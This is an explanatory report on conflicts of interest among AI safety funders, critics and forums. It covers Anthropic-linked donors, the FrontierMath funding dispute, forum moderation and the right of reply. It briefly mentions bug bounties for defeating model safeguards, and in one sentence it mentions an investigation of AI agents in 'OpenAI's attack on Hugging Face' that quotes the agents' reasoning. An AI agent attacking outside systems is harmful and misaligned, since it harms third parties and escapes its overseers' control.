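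Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the rule against breaking digital locks so that they could test AI systems. The office refused in October 2024, leaving the matter largely to the companies. It reasoned that most of the obstacles the researchers described, such as account bans, came from the companies' control of their own services and not from copyright law.

Bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, have grown faster than safe harbors. In August 2024, Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty programme for attacks that defeat its models' safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for getting past its protections against biological weapons required participants to keep their findings confidential under a non-disclosure agreement. It is reasonable to keep a working method of attack secret, but participants should be free to disclose that someone found one.

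In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard wording for a safe harbor covering AI research. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing and promise not to take legal action over it. The standard wording means researchers don't have to interpret a different policy for every model, but it protects them only where a company has adopted it.

A company can allow safety testing while forbidding other uses of its models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that it had followed normal industry practice. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for evaluation and safety work, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. If Anthropic can make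 that exception for its biggest competitor, it could write one into its terms for academics, who have far less to gain from copying Claude.

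## Conflicts of interest among critics, funders and forums

Most of the nonprofits that write about Anthropic have no contract with it, so the company can't edit their reports. But some of their funders have owned shares in Anthropic, married into its leadership or gone to work there. Since the company's share offering in November 2026, its founders and employees have also been among the richest potential donors to AI safety. These ties could make criticism of Anthropic rarer or milder without anyone at the company asking for that.

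### What a conflict of interest is

A person has a conflict of interest when a tie gives them a reason, apart from the merits, to judge or speak a certain way, whether or not they act on it. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when that company appears in her court, even if she would rule fairly. Pointing out a conflict therefore doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct or refute what they have said.

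Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, even though his Anthropic shares gave him a reason to oppose one. People are right to give extra weight to a warning from someone who would lose money if others heeded it.

Financial ties are the easiest to see. Researchers have career ties to a company if they hope to work there, or if they used to work there and still need references. Personal ties, such as marriages, friendships and shared houses, may matter as much as financial ones. They are also harder to remedy, because an employer can hardly ask someone to drop their friends the way it can ask them to sell shares.

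Pressure from a funder is different from self-censorship. A funder that threatens to end a grant over a critical article is suppressing criticism, while a grantee who drops the article because she guesses the funder would dislike it is censoring herself, and her guess may be wrong. Sometimes a senior researcher warns a junior one that the funder will be offended, without having asked the funder. The junior researcher experiences this as pressure, though the funder may know nothing about it. A funder that learns of such fears and does nothing to dispel them bears some responsibility for the silence.

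### Investors, relatives and former colleagues

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in Anthropic's first round, which raised $124 million. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the money that Coefficient Giving has distributed. For several years, the biggest funder of AI safety research depended on a couple who stood to gain if one AI company did well. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that they moved the stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This addresses their private gain, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic prospers, and outsiders can't check what it funds.

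The personal ties are older than Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed on its website that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, where Daniela is president. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky, by then her husband, had joined Anthropic that January to work on safety strategy. Anthropic had not announced the hire. Joe Carlsmith also moved from the funder to Anthropic ten months later.

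Outsiders would now find it harder to learn of a tie like the one behind the OpenAI grant. In August 2017, a few months after that grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such relationships by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. Open Philanthropy kept a few, including those already discussed in public.

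The funder handles conflicts internally instead. Coefficient Giving says its grant investigators must update their lists of relationships at least once a year, and its legal team then recommends what to do. Possible steps include telling the other approvers about the tie, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list, and the organisation discourages them from joining grantees' boards. These rules are sensible and may well prevent biased decisions, but a rejected applicant cannot find out whether the person who turned them down had a close friend at Anthropic.

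GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky also co-founded, discloses much more. Its *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated in May 2025) lists Daniela Amodei as a member of GiveWell's board. It also says that two members of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors run charities that GiveWell funds, and that Amodei takes no part in board decisions about them or their charities. It even mentions an employee who had rented an apartment from a board member of a grantee. GiveWell works mainly on global health, where a disclosed friendship is less likely to be used in a political campaign. Coefficient Giving could disclose conflicts and still protect its staff's privacy by stating, without names, that an independent reviewer assessed a grant because the usual one had a close tie to an AI company.

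Anthropic has sometimes played down these connections, which makes even harmless ties look suspicious. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it was a bit outdated. She is free to reject the label, but she was on GiveWell's board and her husband had co-founded two of the movement's best-known institutions. Several commenters on the EA Forum, including an Anthropic employee, wanted the company to be more open about how closely it was tied to the movement.

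### Donations after Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Many of its 5,300 employees plan to give, although most cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that more than 60 current and former staff have pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity.

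The company matches these gifts with its own shares. According to one employee, it matches gifts from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity, and gifts from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter. If an early employee gives a nonprofit $1 million in shares, the nonprofit can therefore receive $4 million in total. A small nonprofit that offends a few such employees could lose donations worth several years of its budget.

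The founders' pledges are also voluntary and revocable, as Dagens PS notes, and most of the money has no named recipient yet. A nonprofit that hopes for a gift next spring has a reason to be careful now about criticising the donor, while one that already has a five-year grant can do so fairly safely.

Most of the money Anthropic employees donate may go to causes unrelated to AI, and global health and animal welfare charities are also preparing for it. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a direct conflict in the company's safety policy. A February 2026 revision, led by Karnofsky, recommended that outside bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review its safety claims. Karnofsky himself publicly pointed out that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best suited to do these reviews.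 Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

The possible recipients have very different rules:

| Organisation | Policy on money from AI companies and their employees |
|---|---|
| METR | Accepts none from frontier companies or their employees |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Accepts none from frontier companies or, for now, their employees |
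| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Had published no policy on employees' donations as of March 2026 |

METR's formal funding rule was narrower in March 2026, when it excluded money from AI companies, their executives and people METR worked with directly on major risk decisions. METR said that it was stricter in practice and had turned down donations. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes.

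A policy against accepting employees' donations doesn't cover money that arrives through an intermediary. For example, an Anthropic employee can give to a fund at Coefficient Giving or Longview Philanthropy, which then makes its own grants. This reduces the conflict of interest if the intermediary decides independently and never tells the employee who received the money, but it does little if donors can leave when they dislike a grant. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects to work with many new donors but rejects the idea that his organisation belongs to one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient Giving was on track to distribute about $2 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's total.

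TNW makes the broader criticism that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on how much frontier AI companies are worth. If a damning report took 5% off Anthropic's share price, the founders' pledge would lose about $5.6 billion (0.05 × $112 billion). No evaluator would lose more than a small fraction of that, so it is hard to believe that anyone would soften a report to protect the pledge's value. The dependence is a bigger problem in a crash, when outside groups would lose their funding just as companies may be cutting their safety teams.

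Refusing money from funders with conflicts of interest also has drawbacks. Habryka of LessWrong has argued that METR and a related research group avoided Open Philanthropy's money and so took up much of the field's other funding, leaving less for everyone else. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it accounted for a large share of the field's philanthropic funding and urged other donors to correct its blind spots. Donors with no stake in AI would be the best remedy, but few have shown much interest.

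### Whether criticism costs a group its grants

Some people in the field believe that a group that criticises Anthropic too harshly will lose its funding. Holly Elmore makes the strongest version of this claim. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. She says Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that it did so because its staff "serve Anthropic's interests".

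Elmore's account of what the funder told her is evidence, but her explanation of its motives is an inference. Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest, since Karnofsky still worked there and was married to Anthropic's president. But its staff may have thought that street protests would achieve little, as many people with no tie to Anthropic did. Funders reject most proposals, and an applicant who believes her project could save the world will find almost any reason for rejection inadequate.

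Habryka's account is more qualified, though he is one of the funder's harshest critics. In 2024 he listed many people and groups who he thought could no longer get its support, including his own organisation. He called criticism of Anthropic "slightly risky" for a grantee, mainly when the critic said the company was harmful or should stop. He thought grantees could safely mix criticism with praise, and could also attack OpenAI because the funder's relationship with OpenAI was already ruined. He thought the funder had been much worse about this in the past. Most of the refusals he described had other causes, such as Moskovitz's reputation and politics.

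A senior Open Philanthropy grantmaker confirmed part of the political explanation, writing that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said his team recommended such projects to other donors. So the best-documented restriction on these grants concerns party politics and has no clear connection with Anthropic.

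The same grantmaker rejected the charge about criticism. He wrote that frontier companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate, and that several grantees regularly criticised them. He said of such criticism by grantees and their senior staff, "I think this happens too infrequently". A colleague collected about 30 examples from staff and grantees, then corrected the list after readers noticed that two were by journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The list shows that grantees can criticise AI companies and keep their funding. But it doesn't show how many lost their funding or kept quiet, and criticism of OpenAI wouldn't rebut a complaint about Anthropic.

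Habryka's own position also counts against the simplest version of the claim. The nonprofit behind LessWrong has received much of its money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn, who largely finances that fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. Habryka nonetheless exposed the company's secret non-disparagement agreements in 2024, and Tallinn has continued to support him even though he is one of the company's sharpest critics.

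#### "Democratising Risk"

The best-known dispute about funders and criticism began in December 2021, when Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of human extinction had relied too heavily on one "techno-utopian" outlook, and they wanted a wider range of people to help decide which risks humanity should take.

In a post on the EA Forum, Cremer described how colleagues had reacted to drafts of the paper. Many had read it carefully and improved it. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions or poor scholarship, and some tried to stop them from publishing. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them and their institutions funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost sleep, friends and collaborators over the paper.

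They did not say that Open Philanthropy had threatened them. In the discussion that followed, Cremer wrote that she had seen too little evidence to justify the senior scholars' fear, and that her own dealings with people at Open Philanthropy suggested it was unfounded. She thought the funder might be behaving well while researchers who depended on it acted as if it would not. Her critics and defenders often overlooked this comment, which may be the most useful one in the dispute.

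If Cremer is right, senior colleagues had power over her because they could influence jobs and grants. Any who used that influence to try to stop the paper were suppressing criticism, even if they feared for their institutions. Their objections to the paper's quality may also have been sincere. Cremer said the only readers who called the paper lacking in rigour were effective altruists it had upset, but they could still have been right. Because she protected these people's privacy, outsiders cannot judge what each of them did.

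A funder can help reduce this kind of fear even if the funder didn't cause it. It could write into its grant agreements that recipients may criticise it, its donors and any company those donors own, and that criticism will not count against a renewal. It could also tell senior grantees to stop issuing warnings on its behalf.

#### What grant data could show

Published grant databases can't settle the question because they list only successful applicants. An outside researcher would also need confidential access to the rejections, and would have to record what each applicant had said about each company before the funder decided. The researcher could then compare groups that criticised Anthropic with similar groups that criticised OpenAI just as harshly. Comparing critics with non-critics would be misleading, because they differ in many other ways.

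Suppose that 20 critics of OpenAI and 20 critics of Anthropic apply to renew their grants, and the funder renews 16 of the former (80%) and 11 of the latter (55%). Chance could explain the gap of 25 percentage points, because with so few groups the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 53 points. The researcher would need data from several funders or many years of decisions.

Even a large sample with no gap between critics and non-critics wouldn't prove that applicants feel free to speak, because the groups most afraid of losing money would have stayed silent and been counted as non-critics. An anonymous survey could ask these groups what they had left unpublished and why. It could also ask whether the funder or a colleague had warned them, or whether they had guessed at the risk themselves, which the dispute over *Democratising Risk* left unclear.

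### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, lists openings at AI companies on its job board. Its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy. In July 2024, after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, a member of the LessWrong team urged 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the board. He argued that OpenAI had proved manipulative and that the listings sent idealistic people to a company they should not trust.

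The manager of the job board agreed about the manipulation and said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritize safety. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. Since the scandal, the only OpenAI jobs the board had listed were in information security and direct safety work, and he still thought these were good opportunities. 80,000 Hours also added warnings to its listings.

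Critics replied that readers take a listing as an endorsement regardless of disclaimers. One person who organised local AI safety groups considered no longer recommending 80,000 Hours until it at least put warning labels on the job board. She believed newcomers trusted it because it had been around so long. In late 2025 another critic complained that it was still advertising dozens of safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI.

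80,000 Hours has reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because they offer many of the jobs its readers want most. An adviser who helps people into influential jobs may also find it hard to conclude that those jobs do harm. But the manager's argument can be assessed without knowing his motives. If a good security engineer makes it harder for criminals to steal a model, the job may be worth doing even at a badly run company. The public record also doesn't suggest that the ties have silenced the organisation. Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, said OpenAI's reasons for dismissing three safety researchers in 2026 were weak.

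However, the job board can give its readers a career tie to the companies it lists. A graduate who hopes to work at Anthropic next year may decide not to publish an essay calling the company reckless. The board could reduce this effect by listing comparable jobs at government institutes and watchdogs next to company jobs, and by stating each job's pay and any contractual limits on speaking publicly.

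### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that developers could not train their models on the answers. At the time, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%.

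Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark the same day to acknowledge support from OpenAI. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a LessWrong user pointed out that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and that many contributors had not known this. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they had not known OpenAI would have access others lacked. Most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

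Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied on LessWrong that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access to much of the data, until around the time o3 was launched. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically and had not named the company. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, and called its lack of transparency a mistake.

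OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and their solutions. It had promised not to train on them, but Besiroglu described this as a verbal agreement. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that Epoch was finalising a further set whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it that April. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI had cheated in December. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, and the public model was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested.

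The harm was to people who had to make decisions without knowing about OpenAI's role. A mathematician who feared fast progress in AI might have declined to write problems for a leading AI company. Readers of the o3 announcement could not inspect the secret problems, so they had to rely on Epoch's independence. They would have wanted to know that the company reporting the score had paid for the test and held many of the answers. The contract did not forbid Epoch to criticise OpenAI, and there is no evidence that the money changed a problem or a score.

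Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and access alongside its results, and withholds some solutions from the company. It has continued to take money from AI companies, which is defensible if it tells contributors about the money before they start work and can run its own tests. A nonprofit in its position should refuse any contract that conceals the funder, because the longer the secrecy lasts, the more people join who might have declined had they known.

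Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. Some effective altruists called this a betrayal because donors worried about AI had paid for Epoch's research. A colleague who went with him denied that the start-up was using the donors' money or relying substantially on the earlier work. Researchers are entitled to change their views and jobs, but colleagues can be less willing to share information with someone they know may soon join the industry, even if that person has done nothing wrong.

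### What medicine and experiments suggest about remedies

Medical researchers have studied the effects of company money for much longer than AI researchers have. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded studies to report favourable effectiveness results, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would (50 × 1.34).

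Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies were about as careful as the rest and better at *blinding* (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Sponsors can also influence a study by choosing a weak rival treatment for comparison, and an AI company has a similar choice when it decides which tests to pay for.

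The review compared existing studies whose sponsors were not assigned at random, so part of the gap may arise because companies test products they already expect to work. We also can't infer from it how much a shareholder's donation would influence a nonprofit. A drug company usually pays for a particular trial of its own product, whereas an Anthropic employee may give general support to a group that studies several companies. I expect this looser tie to have a smaller effect, though nobody has measured it.

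Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, and it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had 147 students play a game with jars of coins. Some students guessed the value of each jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. Other students acted as advisers, who could examine the jar closely and suggest a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The others earned more when the guess was high, and the experimenters told only some of the guessers about this.

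| What advisers earned money for | Average advice | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

With disclosure, the advisers inflated their figures by another $4.00. The guessers became more sceptical, but they had no good way of knowing how much to subtract. They allowed for only $2.67 of the increase ($6.02 − $3.35), so their guesses rose and they earned less. The researchers suggested that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, and that some exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

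Disclosure works better when people can still give up the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A grantmaker who must disclose a friendship with an applicant may likewise prefer to let a colleague decide on the grant. AI companies could offer cash of equal value instead of shares to employees who judge whether a model is safe. Carlsmith raised this possibility when he joined Anthropic, and noted that paying safety staff less would push good researchers towards other work.

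The coin experiment is a limited guide to AI safety. The students had no reputation to protect, whereas a researcher who exaggerates on LessWrong may be criticized for it for years. Forum readers can also check many arguments, while the guessers got only a glimpse of the jar. FrontierMath was closer to the experiment, because outsiders couldn't see most of the problems. Disclosing OpenAI's role was necessary, but readers could learn how much to discount the score only from independent tests on unseen problems.

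### Critics' own ties

Critics of AI companies have conflicts of interest too. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, Smith reports. Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient Giving, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. OpenAI's staff could fairly point this out. But OpenAI invited Redwood to investigate, and the published report quotes the agents' reasoning, so readers can check the conclusions against some of the evidence.

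Political groups deserve the same scrutiny whichever side they are on. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit associated with the Public First network, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The money can't be used in federal elections, but the group still has a reason to go easy on Anthropic. Leading the Future has a similar reason to go easy on OpenAI, whose president helped fund it.

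Effective altruists who expect Anthropic's staff to fund their favourite causes have a reason to criticise OpenAI more harshly and excuse Anthropic. One commenter on the EA Forum argued that outsiders could reasonably expect the movement to show that its AI proposals were free of this bias. Some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents also come from the movement, so the prospect of funding doesn't determine what everyone says.

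A critic's funding matters more when readers have to take the critic's claims on trust. When Kelsey Piper published OpenAI's exit documents, readers could see the threat to vested equity for themselves, so it would have made little difference who paid her salary. A critic who cites unnamed insiders, or rates one company's safety culture above another's, asks for much more trust and should name any funder with a stake in the conclusion. Readers can also check whether the critic judges similar conduct by different companies consistently. Someone who condemned OpenAI's secret non-disparagement agreements in May 2024 should have objected to Anthropic's when they became public that summer, as Habryka did.

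## Forum rules on removing, answering and judging criticism

Whether readers can find criticism on LessWrong and the EA Forum depends on moderators, other users' votes and the sites' software. AI companies don't run either site, although some of their employees vote and comment on both.

### How a post loses readers

| Action | Who can take it | What readers can still find |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a post to drafts | The author or the moderators | Comments on their writers' profile pages, and sometimes a copy on a mirror site |
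| Editing the text | The author, and moderators in unusual cases | The new version, with or without a note about the change |
| Keeping a post off the front page | Moderators | The whole post, through a link, a search or the author's page |
| Downvoting | Other users | The whole post, lower in the list |
| Rate limit, a cap on how often someone may post or comment | Moderators, or software that reacts to votes | Everything already published, though the author's replies arrive late |

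On both sites, votes count for more when they come from users whose own writing has scored well, so a respected researcher at Anthropic can lower the score of a newcomer's post more than another newcomer could. Rate limits may also make a critic whose comments attract many downvotes wait a day or more between replies. Most downvotes are just opinions, and nobody has shown that an AI company organised any. But if a manager asked staff to vote down a critical post, that would be suppression, because the company would be using its power over its employees to bury the post without answering it.

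LessWrong's moderators prefer front-page posts that explain rather than persuade and that will still be useful in a few years. A warning about a company can easily fail both tests, but moderators do put harsh criticism on the front page. On 19 November 2026, it included *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), in which Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called Anthropic's public communications "slimy".

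The EA Forum's moderators made a more doubtful decision in 2023, when a user posted an attack on Eliezer Yudkowsky's record as a thinker. They moved the post to the "Personal Blog" category, saying that its connection to doing good was unclear. Users objected, and the moderators took more than a week to answer in detail. One of them then called the official explanation "unambiguously bad" and moved the post back. The moderator who had pushed hardest for the move admitted that he might have overreacted because he had spent more than ten years watching people enjoy hating Yudkowsky.

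The post probably lost few readers because of the move, which seems only to have added a small icon. But users had no way of knowing this, and some reasonably concluded that the forum was protecting an influential man. The post had originally contained insults, which its author later edited out, and the moderator thought in hindsight that he should have just asked for that edit instead of moving the post.

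A similar misunderstanding arose when the author of a post about women in effective altruism withdrew it in 2022. She had found the replies hostile and did not have time to answer them. Visitors to the old link saw only a message saying they did not have access, and some took this as evidence of censorship. The developers soon added to the message that authors usually remove such posts themselves. Another user complained that her decision had also hidden many thoughtful comments. She could have blanked the post and left the discussion up, but some of the comments had upset her.

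### Requests to remove a post

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a website from liability for what its users write. LessWrong would therefore face little legal risk if it refused a company's demand to delete a user's allegedly defamatory post, but the company could still sue the user. The protection doesn't cover what a site's own staff write for it.

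If a critic posts a company's leaked memo, however, the company can send the site a copyright takedown notice, and the site must remove the memo promptly to keep its legal immunity. The critic can object, for example by arguing that quoting the memo was fair use. Unless the company sues, the site then restores the memo after 10 to 14 business days, by which time most people will have stopped discussing it.

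English law has a procedure for defamation complaints about anonymous posts. To keep a particular legal defence, the site must forward the complaint to the writer within 48 hours and remove the post if the writer doesn't respond within five days. A critic who rarely checks an old email account could lose a true post this way.

The forums' norms mainly cover how users should treat one another. They ask for honesty and civility, and the EA Forum forbids users from revealing other people's private information. The clearest guidance on requests from outsiders is a remark by an EA Forum moderator, who wrote that they do not edit users' posts without a very good reason, such as a request to remove sensitive information. The remark does not settle whether an unreleased test result counts as sensitive.

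By early December 2026, no request from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to take down a post on either forum had become public. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since the forums do not regularly publish the requests they receive. But the companies have little need to ask, because their employees can answer in the comments, which is easy and attracts less attention than a deletion.

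The closest cases involve people with ties to a company. In 2025 Mikhail Samin, who runs a small AI governance nonprofit, posted on X what he called a rumour, from a single source, that Red Queen Bio, a biotechnology start-up backed by OpenAI, planned to automate the production of viruses. By Samin's account, a founder denied one detail but answered none of his questions. Samin later wrote that he would probably have deleted the post if someone had privately explained the laboratory's safeguards to him. Deleting it because an explanation had persuaded him would not have been suppression, but people who had already read the rumour would never have learned the answer.

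The removal of a remark by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is harder to interpret. The remark concerned what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told him about the company's plans. A LessWrong user who quoted it had seen it before it was taken down, but did not say who removed it or why. If Moskovitz deleted it himself, nobody suppressed it, but the public still lost evidence about a promise.

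### The right of reply

The right of reply is the practice of letting a criticised party see and answer a criticism before or when it is published. The party gets a chance to correct errors and have its answer published, but it cannot veto the criticism, and the critic still decides when to publish.

Two anonymous critiques from 2023 show that critics can offer a right of reply without softening their criticism. The writers examined Redwood Research and then Conjecture, a London alignment start-up whose chief executive was Connor Leahy. They sent Conjecture a draft and published its response alongside their own text. They also asked several experienced researchers for comments and set up a form for anonymous replies. They judged that Conjecture's research, taken together, would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, the least demanding kind of academic publication. They also said the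 company had misrepresented itself to outsiders, and advised funders to give it no more money until it dealt with their main concerns.

Conjecture could answer the criticism of its research because everyone could read the same posts. It would have found it much harder to answer the claims about Leahy's character, some of which came from people who had asked for confidentiality. The writers admitted that they could not give details and that this made it hard for Conjecture to respond. Seeing a draft does little to help someone accused of misleading unnamed people at an unspecified meeting. The writers could have asked their sources for permission to give at least the year and the kind of meeting.

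#### When a request for delay becomes pressure

On 7 September 2023, Ben Pace, who worked for the organisation that runs LessWrong, published complaints by former employees about their treatment at Nonlinear, a small group that supported AI safety projects. He had spent months investigating and paid his two main sources $5,000 each. Shortly before publication, he went through the allegations with Nonlinear's founders, who asked for another week to gather their evidence. When he refused, Emerson Spartz, one of the founders, threatened to sue Pace and his employer for libel if they published without waiting.

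Pace published anyway and told readers about the threat. The former employees were afraid of retaliation, and his colleagues worried that Nonlinear would use the week to pressure them. In December Nonlinear published a very long reply, with screenshots, that disputed much of the post. For example, Pace had reported a complaint that nobody in the house would fetch vegan food for a sick employee, and Nonlinear produced messages in which a founder offered to help. An acquaintance of both sides had sent Pace screenshots on this point hours before he published. No lawsuit became public.

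Nonlinear's request for a week's delay was reasonable, because it said how it would use the time and the investigation had already taken several months. Pace had a reason to refuse if he believed his sources were in danger. But he could have delayed only the claims Nonlinear said it could disprove, or at least read the late screenshots and changed the passage about food.

The threat made the request coercive, because Pace now risked a penalty he could not estimate if he refused. That doesn't mean the allegations were true, but the evidence Nonlinear produced later doesn't excuse the threat.

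A critic who is asked to delay a post can ask what the other side will produce and by what date. If it names a document, waiting a few days will usually improve the post. If it only asks for more time, and then asks again, it is probably hoping that interest will fade. The critic should also weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of an error. Waiting does more harm when a vote or product launch is imminent, or when the company may try to identify a source. Errors are especially harmful to private people, because many readers will never see the correction. A large company with a press office can usually answer a factual question within two days, whereas a nonprofit of three people may need a week.

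### How careful critics must be

In a long post published on LessWrong and the EA Forum on 28 November 2025, Samin argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy and would remain so unless its governance changed. He wrote that Amodei had given early investors and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it later pushed the frontier without acknowledging a change of policy. He also accused Anthropic of weakening its safety commitments, lobbying against strong regulation and misdescribing its former non-disparagement terms. His evidence included published documents and private conversations. He flagged one claim about Anthropic's motives as speculative because he could not confirm it with several independent sources.

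Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that there was a good deal of evidence of "shady things" and that somebody should collect it. But he thought Samin had written the post to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to understand the company. He thought a good critique states a standard of behaviour and measures the company against it. Without a standard, "untrustworthy" could mean worse than OpenAI, worse than an ordinary company or worse than an honest friend. When Samin asked for examples, Ngo listed sentences that mixed evidence with inference. In one, Samin wrote that Anthropic was now "basically just as focused on commercializing" as OpenAI, and readers could not tell whether he had compared the companies' staffing or was just noting that both sold products.

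Ngo's comment also had faults. He speculated that Samin's Russian background might have made him suspicious of powerful institutions, and Samin rightly called this unacceptable. Ngo also disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, which readers could take into account. The digression drew attention away from the allegations, and several commenters asked everyone to return to the facts.

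A member of Anthropic's alignment team then said that he had a lot of non-public information pointing in very different directions, and that some of Samin's sources had lied about the company before. Another user replied that nobody could evaluate these claims. Because the employee gave no details, he was only asking readers to defer to his judgement. He may well have been right about the facts, and he probably could not share them. But if Samin had written only "I have private information that Anthropic is dishonest", readers would have dismissed him.

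The argument for demanding care from critics runs roughly as follows:

1. Most readers remember a post's conclusion and don't check its evidence.
2. If a post mixes established facts with guesses, readers can't tell which parts to rely on, and the company can rebut the weakest claim and ignore the rest.
3. After several such posts, people in the company stop listening and outsiders discount accurate criticism too.
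4. Careless criticism therefore destroys both trust and information, even when its conclusion happens to be true.

Those who want more tolerance for imperfect criticism can reply:

1. The evidence that would settle many allegations is inside the company.
2. The company decides what to release, and employees who reveal more put their jobs at risk.
3. If critics must prove every claim and explain the full context, only insiders and people the company chooses to help can meet the standard.
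4. Demanding standards therefore work like a tax on outsiders, and the most secretive company benefits most.

Both arguments are sound within their scope, because they mostly concern different standards. The first is for requiring critics to separate what they know from what they infer, which an outsider can do with an extra hour of editing. The second is against requiring proof, which an outsider may be unable to provide with any amount of work.

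Suppose outsiders have 100 suspicions about a company, of which 60 are correct. A forum that requires documents publishes 16 allegations, 15 of them correct (94%), and excludes the other 45 correct ones. A forum with no standards publishes all 100, and its readers can expect only 60% of them to be correct. A third forum also publishes all 100 but makes critics label which allegations have documents behind them. Its readers can see that the 16 documented allegations are reliable and that the other 84, of which 45 are correct (54%), are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

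The third forum's 39 false suspicions can still hurt people, even with a label attached. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence when the target is a named junior employee than when it is a company with its own lawyers and press office. The forum could also expect more from a company that has the evidence to disprove a claim. If Anthropic could refute a claim by releasing one dated document but won't say why it is withholding it, readers may fairly become a little more suspicious.

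Ngo admitted that holding Samin to a high standard made criticism harder, and said he did not know how to balance this against the harm of careless accusations. He thought the community had historically trusted the companies too readily.

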